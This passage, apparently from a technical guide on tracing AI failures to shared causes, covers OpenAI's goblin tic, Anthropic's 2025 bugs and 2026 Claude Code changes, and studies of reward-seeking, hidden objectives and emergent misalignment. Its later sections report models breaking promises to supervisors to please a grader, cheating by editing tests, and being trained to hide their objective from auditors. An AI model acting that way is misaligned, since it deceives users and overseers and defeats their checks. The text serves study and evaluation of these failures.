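Only the first description predicts all three answers. If each of the two wrong answers could plausibly have been any of 20 values, a false description would match both by luck about once in 400 attempts. The question that the model gets right is just as useful, because it rules out a description that fits all the original failures, that the model always adds 40 minutes.

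The smaller-from-larger rule in subtraction passes the same test, which an evaluator can run with any of the executable rules that Chen and colleagues collected. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) generates examples of pupils' errors and requires that the misconception lead to the wrong answer and that it can also be inferred from that answer.

The test can show that a diagnosis is incomplete. In one of ErrorMap's examples, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space, and it answered 166 instead of 48. ErrorMap attributed the error to using the formula for planes in general position, which did not apply. But that formula gives 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Counting the 36 pairs of planes twice would give exactly 166. If the model did this, it should answer 121 for eight planes, where the formula gives 93.

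Predicting the exact wrong answer works best when a question has many possible wrong answers, so yes-or-no questions are of little use. For an agent, the evaluator can predict a specific wrong action, such as stopping before it saves a file. A correct prediction supports a rule for what the model does, but to find out why the model follows that rule, the evaluator has to change the suspected cause.

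## Tracing scattered failures in released systems

Once a system is in use, most reports of failure come from people who aren't testing it. They describe mistakes loosely and seldom try to reproduce them, but the company can often find out when a failure happened and which model, settings and servers were involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have published three investigations that used this kind of information. One traced oddities in unrelated conversations to a single cause. In each of the other two, users thought they were seeing a single decline, but it had three causes.

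### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The model was using the creatures as metaphors, and OpenAI did not find the increases alarming.

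The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one part of its traffic. ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", added a prompt that told the model to be a playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Relative to the average response, the rates were

Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7

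all other traffic: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.34

so Nerdy's rate was about 78 times that of everything else. If 100,000 responses contained 300 goblins, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would have 200 of them, or eight per 100 responses. The other 97,500 would have 100, or about one per 1,000.

If the model had picked up a trend from the internet, the words would have been spread more evenly. But the concentration alone did not point to a fault in training, because a prompt that asks for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins. OpenAI suspected training because the words became more common from one model version to the next.

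In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI compared outputs from this stage that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Using the same task matters because a request for a fairy tale might lead to both goblins and high scores. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

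A reward unaffected by the words would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest that can produce 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 in favour. If the datasets were independent, such a reward would favour the words in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or a playful style that often came with them, though either preference would have made goblins more common. Scoring the same output again with the goblin replaced would distinguish the two preferences.

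The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI so tracked outputs with and without the prompt during training, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if the rate doubles from 4 to 8 mentions per 100 responses with the prompt and from 0.05 to 0.1 without it, the rate with the prompt is still 80 times the rate without it. A failure can therefore be heavily concentrated in one setting even when the same cause produces it everywhere.

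OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. It explained that when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, a rewarded tic can get into those examples and then into the model's ordinary style. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

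Two rates that rise together could both depend on some other change in training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the spread more directly by training small open models on answers that mentioned goblins.

| Training | Goblins under the persona prompt used in training | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no added prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
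| With no added prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When a model learned the habit only under a persona prompt, the habit hardly spread to other prompts. When the model already had the habit in its ordinary behaviour, the same training increased it under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. This fits OpenAI's account if some creature words had already reached the general training examples. But Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by example rather than by reward, so their result shows that such a spread is possible without establishing that it happened in ChatGPT.

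How far a habit spreads also depends on the prompt used in training. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under others. Across 120 trained models, habits spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state closer to its default. An evaluator who finds a failure in one setting should therefore check others, especially if the first is close to the default.

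### Three bugs in Claude

Users began reporting worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models in early August 2025. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. The developer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early notice that attributed poor responses from Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28 to a single cause, a new version of the software that runs the models. According to the notice, Opus 4 had the same problem.

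That explanation was reasonable for those days and models, but a change made on August 25 could not have caused complaints three weeks earlier. On September 9, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two separate bugs affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. The full report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, listed three bugs on September 17.

| Bug | Start | Models | Platforms | Repair |
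|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own services, Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI | From September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API, on Google's TPU chips | By September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API, on Google's TPU chips | September 4 to 12 |

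The *routing bug* sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent. The share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a rare fault can affect that many people. If 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 would have a 30 percent chance of being affected at least once. The actual errors clustered by user, because someone whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each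 other.

The *corruption bug* occasionally gave a high probability to a token (a word or part of a word) that made no sense in context. A few users who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The *compiler bug* was the hardest to diagnose. When a model generates text, it calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a faster, approximate method to find these tokens. The compiler, which translates the program into chip instructions, had a fault that sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the fault appeared also depended on unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had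 turned on debugging tools.

This intermittent fault in choosing next words was the earlier example of an unstable failure with a shared cause. Rerunning a prompt would have made the failure look like chance. Reading the prompts would not have helped much either, because the fault depended on how the servers processed them.

The compiler bug also existed before its symptoms appeared. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the calculation. They then removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug.

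Anthropic rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and, after noticing user reports that matched the bug, for Opus 3 on September 12. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. The number of Sonnet 4 failures caused by the compiler is therefore unknown, and all three bugs may have affected that model during the last week of August.

### Three changes to Claude Code

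In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 of its sessions. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that Laurenzo found the decline coincided with an update that hid the model's written reasoning. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that the update changed only the display. Stored transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so someone analysing them could wrongly conclude that the model was reasoning less.

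Cherny pointed instead to two changes. In February, Anthropic had let the model decide how long to think, and in March it had lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) also linked the complaints to the effort setting and described widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company denied degrading its models to cope with demand.

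Two users' experiences suggested that the effort setting explained only part of the problem. One replied to Cherny that setting effort to the maximum had ended the terrible sessions. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft whom Nolan quotes, had also set effort to the maximum and still found the tool "extremely sloppy". Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they are what an evaluator would expect if some sessions had a second fault.

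They did, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default effort, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. This affected people who kept the default, as most did. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26 it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program should have done this once, when the user returned, but it did it again on every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
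- On April 16 it told the model to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its final answer. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made the model's code worse. Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

The deletion bug explains two complaints that an evaluator sorting by symptom would probably have put in different categories. The model was forgetful and repeated itself because the bug deleted its earlier reasoning, including its reasons for making changes. Some users also reached their usage limits unusually fast, which Anthropic believes happened because the deletions stopped the system from reusing stored work from earlier turns.

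None of the three changes affected developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, so the faults were in the scaffold. Most of the lost points on CORE-Bench Hard also came from the scaffold.

The three changes can't explain the drop in reasoning of about 67 percent that Laurenzo's figures show by late February, because all three came later. The hidden transcripts may account for the drop, or the February change to the model's thinking time may, but Anthropic does not list that change among the causes. Current versions of the program also had none of the three faults between April 10 and 16, so a new complaint from that week would point to an outdated installation or something else.

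### Onset and traffic segment as clues

A *traffic segment* is a part of the system's use that has something in common, such as a model, platform or setting. Knowing which segment has a problem is most useful when the evaluator also knows when the problem began. Suppose a model gets 5 complaints per 10,000 sessions on both the developer's own service and a partner's. After a software update on the developer's service, complaints rise to 20 there and to 8 at the partner. The update can't have caused the partner's rise of 3, which may come from news coverage that prompts people to complain. If the coverage had the same effect on both services, it accounts for 3 of the developer's 15 additional complaints per 10,000 sessions, and the other 12 must come from the update or something else specific to the developer's service.

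The table compares the clues in the three investigations.

| Clue | Goblins | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in one setting | 78 times the rate elsewhere | No single setting; each bug affected certain models | No single setting; default effort, resumed sessions, then new instructions |
| Time of onset | Rose over several model versions, from GPT-5.1 | August 5, 25 and 26, and a jump on August 29 | March 4, March 26 and April 16 |
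| Platform | ChatGPT, then also OpenAI's programming agent Codex | Two bugs only on Anthropic's API, one also on partners' platforms | Claude Code and related products, but not the API |
| Response to a rollback | Fell when OpenAI retired Nerdy, though the habit had spread | Each bug needed its own repair | Each change needed its own reversal |

A fault in the servers or the scaffold usually starts on the day of a change and stops when someone reverses that change. A habit learned in training is part of the model, so it appears wherever people use that model and changes from one version to the next. Withdrawing the Nerdy setting removed the prompt but could not remove what the model had already learned.

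A fault may begin before the date when failures increase. In 2025, complaints about Claude jumped on August 29, when a change sent more traffic to a bug that was already more than three weeks old. Reversing that change would have reduced the share of traffic affected, but not to zero. Likewise, restoring the December workaround would have hidden the compiler bug again. An evaluator should therefore check whether a recent change exposed an older fault, as well as whether it introduced a new one.

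### Why standard evaluations missed the faults

Part of the answer is that unaffected requests dilute a bug's effect on the overall score. Suppose a model normally fails 10 percent of a 1,000-item test, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. If the routing bug affected 0.8 percent of requests, it would reach eight items, and even if the model failed all of them, the failure rate would rise only to 10.7 percent. In the worst hour, the bug would reach 160 items. If it doubled the failure rate on those, the overall rate would be 11.6 percent, still within the margin. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to Anthropic, so some faults would not have changed the final score.

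The tests also ran under different conditions from real use. Anthropic did not continuously test the live service, where the routing bug was. The deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which never happens in a test that runs each task straight through. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One was running only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

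The word limits had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3 percent. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model passes 80 percent of 500 tasks, the difference between two separate runs has a margin of error of about 5 points, though comparing the results task by task would narrow it.

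Lowering the default effort was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and the company accepted them in exchange for speed. A grader that checks whether answers are correct would not catch the goblins, since an answer can call a software bug a little goblin and still be correct.

### When to suspect one cause

Suspecting a single cause was right for the goblins but wrong for both declines in Claude, partly because the goblin failure was described more specifically. "Goblin" is a rare word with a narrow meaning, and a model is unlikely to start overusing it for several unrelated reasons at once. "Worse answers" could describe the effect of almost any fault. That description resembles a topic label such as "time calculation", while the overuse of "goblin" is closer to a predictable wrong answer.

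The same specific symptom can have different causes in different systems. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex occasionally switched languages mid-sentence, much as Claude had. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) traced the switching to a bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens, which affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Claude's stray Thai had come from a faulty server configuration.

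OpenAI, like Anthropic, started with a vague complaint that its programming tool was getting worse. It changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the hardware that produced the answer, and removed more than 60 optional software settings to reduce the number of possible causes. The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and accuracy fell each time the program summarised a long conversation to make room for more. The share of sessions with such summaries was rising, so part of the apparent decline may have come from changes in how people used the tool.

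Anthropic's early explanations identified real causes. The August 25 rollout damaged Opus 4.1, and the lower effort setting made Claude Code worse, but each explanation covered only some of the dates and segments in which users had reported trouble. An evaluator can check for this by removing the failures that a proposed cause could have produced and seeing how many are left. For the 2025 rollout, all the complaints from early August would have remained.

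## Testing a suspected belief or shortcut by changing it

OpenAI and Anthropic could trace their failures partly because they had records of what had changed in their systems and when. An evaluator with a list of forty similar failures usually has no such record, so they have to make a change themselves. An *intervention test* changes the suspected cause and counts which failures disappear and which remain. This test gives the strongest evidence for a shared cause because it tests the definition directly instead of relying on how alike the failures look.

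### The treated group and its comparisons

Suppose a library's AI assistant gives wrong due dates, charges fines too early and refuses renewals that the rules allow. The evaluator suspects that the model believes loans last two weeks, when the library now allows three. To test this, the evaluator corrects only that belief, for example with a little extra training, and reruns 40 failures that it could explain, called the treated group. Some failures can disappear on a rerun even without the correction, and some changes improve a model's answers in general, so the test also needs two comparisons.

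| Group | Change | Failures that disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 40 suspected failures | Loan period corrected | 34 (85%) |
| 40 unrelated failures | Loan period corrected | 3 (7.5%) |
| 40 suspected failures | None (plain rerun) | 2 (5%) |

About two of the 34 would have passed on a plain rerun, so the correction removed about 32 of the 40 failures, or 80 percent, with a 95 percent margin of about 13 points. The margin would be wider if the 40 questions came from only a few templates. The rerun matters more when failures are less stable. If each of the 40 items passed three times in ten, about 12 would pass with no change.

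The unrelated failures, such as wrong opening hours, show whether the correction was narrow. Only three disappeared, about as many as in the plain rerun. If 30 had disappeared, the extra training would have reduced errors in general, and the 34 would be weak evidence about loan periods.

McNemar's test, a standard check for before-and-after results, uses only the items whose results differ between two runs. If the two items that passed on the plain rerun also passed with the correction, then 32 items passed only with the correction and none passed only without it. If the correction had no effect, the chance that all 32 differences would be in the same direction is about one in two billion.

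Six of the suspected failures remain. The evaluator may have put them in the wrong group, the correction may not have reached those questions, or they may have a second cause. These six go back on the list of unexplained failures. As in the tests for dependence, the evaluator should choose the groups in advance. The test should also include items the model used to pass, since the correction may create new failures. A permanent repair needs further tests.

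### Removing a cause and adding it

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports a test of this kind inside the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts were everyday requests with a slightly unkind or unsuitable premise. Of 100 such requests, the model answered 58 and responded to the other 42 with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali suspected that a single *direction* controlled which response the model gave. A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be present more or less strongly.

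To find the direction, Jalal-Kamali took half of the prompts and subtracted the average activity before an answer from the average activity before a clarifying question. The other half served as the test. If h is the model's activity and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

h − (h·v)v

is the same activity with that pattern removed. With this change at every layer, clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9. Fourteen prompts switched from a question to an answer and two switched the other way, which would happen by chance about four times in 1,000. Removing a random direction left 19 clarifying questions, although it changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the two halves, the count fell from 23 to 5, and the random direction left it at 23.

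The random direction acts as a placebo. It shows that disturbing the model is not enough to change the behaviour. Neither a plain rerun nor a group of unrelated failures can show this.

Removing a suspected cause tests whether it is *necessary*, that is, whether the failures stop without it. Adding it tests whether it is *sufficient* to produce them. Jalal-Kamali did both. As the direction's strength was raised from strongly negative to strongly positive in seven steps, the share of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0 to 86 percent. Some clarifying questions remained after the direction was removed, so it explains most but not all of the behaviour.

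### Implanting opposite beliefs

A belief is harder to change than a direction, because nobody knows exactly where a model stores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, is a joint study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research. They suspected some models of *reward-seeking*, which means doing what they believe their grader rewards even when users or developers want something else. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4.

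Usually the grader rewards what the developer intended, so a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-meaning one. Their behaviour differs only if the model believes that the grader rewards something else. An evaluator could say so in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

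Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, described in their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wrote a description of an imaginary world in which the belief is true. A language model broke the description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The model under test then learned to predict the text of these documents, as it had with real documents in its original training. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI model acting on it, because the model under test might then simply have copied the behaviour.

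Implanting one belief isn't enough to show why a model's behavior changed. Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the model starts using them in place of loops. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may simply have made comprehensions more prominent in its output. In an early experiment, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and implanted the belief that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and used comprehensions.

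The researchers therefore train two mirror-image copies of each model. In copy 1, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In copy 2, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in copy 1 − rate of comprehensions in copy 2

Invented numbers show how the gap separates the explanations.

| What the model does | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Grader gap |
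|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Uses comprehensions more because the documents mention them | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A rate already close to 0 or 100 percent can't move much further, so to average over several features, the researchers convert each rate r to log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), before subtracting. On that scale, a rise from 50 to 73 percent is about as large as a rise from 90 to 96 percent.

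The four checkpoints tested came from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The implanted beliefs concerned three coding-style questions and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed little. If later checkpoints had simply become more obedient to any authority in the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

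The researchers then implanted beliefs about honesty. In one pair of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other pair, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the job. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

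| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, produced a similar pattern. The early checkpoint also shows why researchers need to implant the opposite belief too. Both of its copies broke the promise much less often than the original model, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. A researcher who had implanted only the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task would have seen promise-breaking fall and might have concluded that the model resists its grader.

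To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the authority each copy was trained to please. On the three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, which is plausible, but a bias in the method towards the grader would produce the same result.

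Two models from another organisation, Redwood Research, provided a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests used to score their work. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more deeply.

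The experiment changes what a model believes about its grader but leaves its tendency to follow the grader unchanged. It can therefore show that this tendency is a shared cause of style choices and broken promises. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned or recalled the implanted belief. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and on some tests the models seldom recalled the belief.

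### One objective behind many habits

Suppose a model puts chocolate in recipes, writes numbers with needless decimal places, recommends films and urges users to vote. An evaluator would probably sort these habits into four categories. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers built a model in which habits like these had one source. They had trained it to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. (A reward model is a program that grades answers during training.)

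In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on synthetic documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then generated several answers to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the ones that exploited the most biases.

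This second stage left out five biases, which the model knew about only from the documents. The model still exploited them more often after the second stage, so the training had apparently taught it something more general than the individual habits it had practised. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well.

Sheshadri and colleagues finally trained the model to hide its objective. Before that, an automated interviewer could get the model to admit that it was exploiting the biases. Afterwards the model almost never admitted it, even when the interviewer already knew the secret. Asking a model why it behaves oddly therefore cannot replace an intervention.

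In Anthropic's original experiment, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified it. The fourth, which could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found one internal feature that was active when their model added film recommendations, needless decimals, population figures or appeals to vote. It was also active on the documents that described these biases. The feature is a good candidate for a shared mechanism, but they did not test this by switching it off. In the original Llama model, it also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so switching it off might affect much more than the biases.

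### Persona features

OpenAI researchers ran that kind of test on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area can start giving malicious answers in unrelated areas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a copy of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

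The researchers looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then turned each one up in the original GPT-4o, limiting the strength so that at most 10 percent of answers became incoherent. When they checked for misaligned answers, ten features stood out.

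The most powerful feature was usually most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers to questions about health, money and politics. Turning it down suppressed such answers in copies that had learned to give them from insecure code or bad advice. Changing this one feature therefore affected answers to unrelated prompts in models that had gone wrong after different training.

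The toxic persona was one of several related causes. Strengthening it produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while a feature related to sarcasm did produce factual errors. Copies of GPT-4o trained on different data had different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none matched the mixture that any single feature produced. An evaluator who counted only malicious answers would have found only one cause.

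### How an edit can mislead

A change to a model's internal activity may affect much more than the suspected cause. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of several model families, reports that directions taken from one model and transferred to another greatly reduced misaligned behaviour, but failed every test of whether the effect was specific to those directions. The second model may have been sensitive to almost any similar disturbance.

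A change that damages a model can also appear to fix it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-32B that gave misaligned answers 21 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing its misalignment direction from a limited band of layers reduced this to 10 percent, while removing a random direction left it at about 22 percent. Removing the misalignment direction from every layer reduced the rate to 3 percent but made more of the answers incoherent. Since only coherent answers could be counted as misaligned, some of the further drop may have come from answers becoming incoherent.

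Drake and Eberstadt built a second direction without using any misaligned model. Adding it to three different models made all of them give misaligned answers. Removing it from the model trained on medical advice didn't help, and 27 percent of that model's answers were still misaligned. The second direction can therefore cause misaligned answers, but there is no evidence that it caused them in this model. The comparison is less clean, however, because removal was most effective at the last layer.

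Conversely, adding something can make failures disappear without revealing their cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that became less active after training on bad advice. Turning the most affected one back up reduced misaligned answers to below 1 percent in every misaligned copy, but turning down many of the best such features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment but do not drive it. An evaluator who finds a remedy like this still has to look for the cause.

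A cause found in one model may not apply to another with the same symptoms. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction made it safer, but removing the direction found in a sister model trained on insecure code made the medical-advice model significantly more misaligned.

Two causes can also each produce the same error on their own, so that removing only one changes almost nothing. For example, the library assistant might believe that loans last two weeks, and the web page it consults might give the same old rule.

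| Belief corrected | Web page corrected | Failures left, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 |
| Yes | No | 38 |
| No | Yes | 37 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 |

An evaluator who tried only one correction at a time would conclude that neither the belief nor the page was to blame, but making both corrections removes 37 failures. The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, divides the credit by averaging the number of failures each correction removes over every possible order. Correcting the belief removes 2 failures if it comes first and 34 if it comes second, an average of 18. Correcting the page removes 3 if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, an average of 19.

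During training, too, a model may get around a penalty on some features by using others. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised a small set of misalignment features while they trained Llama-3.1-8B on bad advice. This prevented up to 95 percent of the misaligned answers, but they returned when training went on for much longer, apparently because the model had started to use other features or layers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to penalise a single trait direction, which failed because training moved the trait to other directions.

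Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 percent, but steering with random directions caused no increase. A feature that controls a finished model's behaviour may therefore be the wrong one to suppress during training.

Finally, beliefs that researchers implant may differ from those a model picks up naturally. A model may hold an implanted belief less firmly, or connect it to fewer other things it has learned. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their test models may have learned surface patterns instead of deep preferences, and that they did not broadly compare each model's behaviour on unrelated prompts before and after training on the documents.

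Two models implanted with the same objective can behave differently. In Anthropic's original model, asking for text about "the assistant" in the third person revealed something about the reward-model biases in 11.4 percent of samples. In Sheshadri and colleagues' finished replica, the same technique almost never worked. Experiments with implanted causes are good for checking whether a method can find a known cause, but they are weaker evidence about how often natural failures have such a cause.

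### Testing from outside

Most evaluators can send prompts to a commercial model but can't retrain it or see its internal activity. For example, they couldn't have compared the reward scores that led OpenAI to the source of the goblins. They can still change the model's input and use the same groups and comparisons.

The simplest test of a suspected false belief is to state the correct fact in the prompt. The evaluator adds "Loans last three weeks" to the 40 suspected failures and to 40 unrelated ones, and reruns the suspected failures unchanged. A fourth run adds an irrelevant true sentence of similar length as a control, like the random direction. If only the sentence about loans corrects the due dates, fines and renewals, those errors all depended on the same missing or mistaken fact.

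This test can't distinguish a false belief from ignorance, because the sentence would also help a model that had been guessing. The original wrong answers would indicate a false belief if the due dates were all exactly a week too early. If the failures remain, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the sentence or relied more on its memory. Højmark and colleagues consider prompts too unreliable for measuring reward-seeking, but a model has much less reason to suspect a test when the prompt is about a library's loan period.

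To test a suspected shortcut or faulty rule, the evaluator can make the smallest change to the question that should alter the model's answer. A model that subtracts clock times as if an hour had 100 minutes should correctly answer 2 hours 30 minutes for a trip from 9:20 to 11:50. Moving both times 15 minutes later, to 9:35 and 12:05, leaves the correct answer the same, but the faulty rule now gives 3 hours 10 minutes. The evaluator can also change a question the model gets wrong so that the rule no longer applies. If the question gives 9:50 and 11:20 as 590 and 680 minutes after midnight, the model should get it right.

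*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) turns this into a general procedure. A language model compares failed solutions with correct ones and proposes conditions that may have caused the failures. The method then adds these conditions to questions the tested model solved and removes or simplifies them in questions it failed, recalculating the correct answer where necessary. It can also test the conditions in combination and assign each one a Shapley value, so that two conditions both get credit when either is enough to cause the failure.

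Rewriting a question to remove the suspected condition may also make it shorter or easier, and the model may pass it for that reason. The evaluator can check by making an equally large change that leaves the condition in place, such as writing the clock times in words. If the model fails that version but passes the version that gives them as minutes after midnight, the evaluator can rule out that any rewording helps.

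## What a fix removes and what it leaves

An intervention test can use a crude change, such as an extra sentence in the prompt, because it only has to show whether a suspected cause is real. A repair also has to work on new questions without making correct answers wrong. Rerunning the failures that prompted the repair can't test either requirement.

### Holding back some of the failures

Before anyone designs a fix, the evaluator randomly splits the failures suspected of sharing a cause into two parts. The developer works with one part, and the evaluator keeps the other, the *held-out failures*, to test the fix. Items from the same template should go in the same part, or the developer will in effect have seen the held-out ones. The evaluator also writes new items that fit the suspected cause and reruns a sample of items the model previously got right, which programmers call a regression check.

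Suppose the library assistant has 40 failures that seem to come from treating loans as two weeks long. One developer pastes the correct answers to 20 of the failed items into the assistant's instructions. Another uses the same 20 items to design extra training that corrects the error. The table shows how many items pass.

| Items | Plain rerun | Answers pasted in | Belief corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
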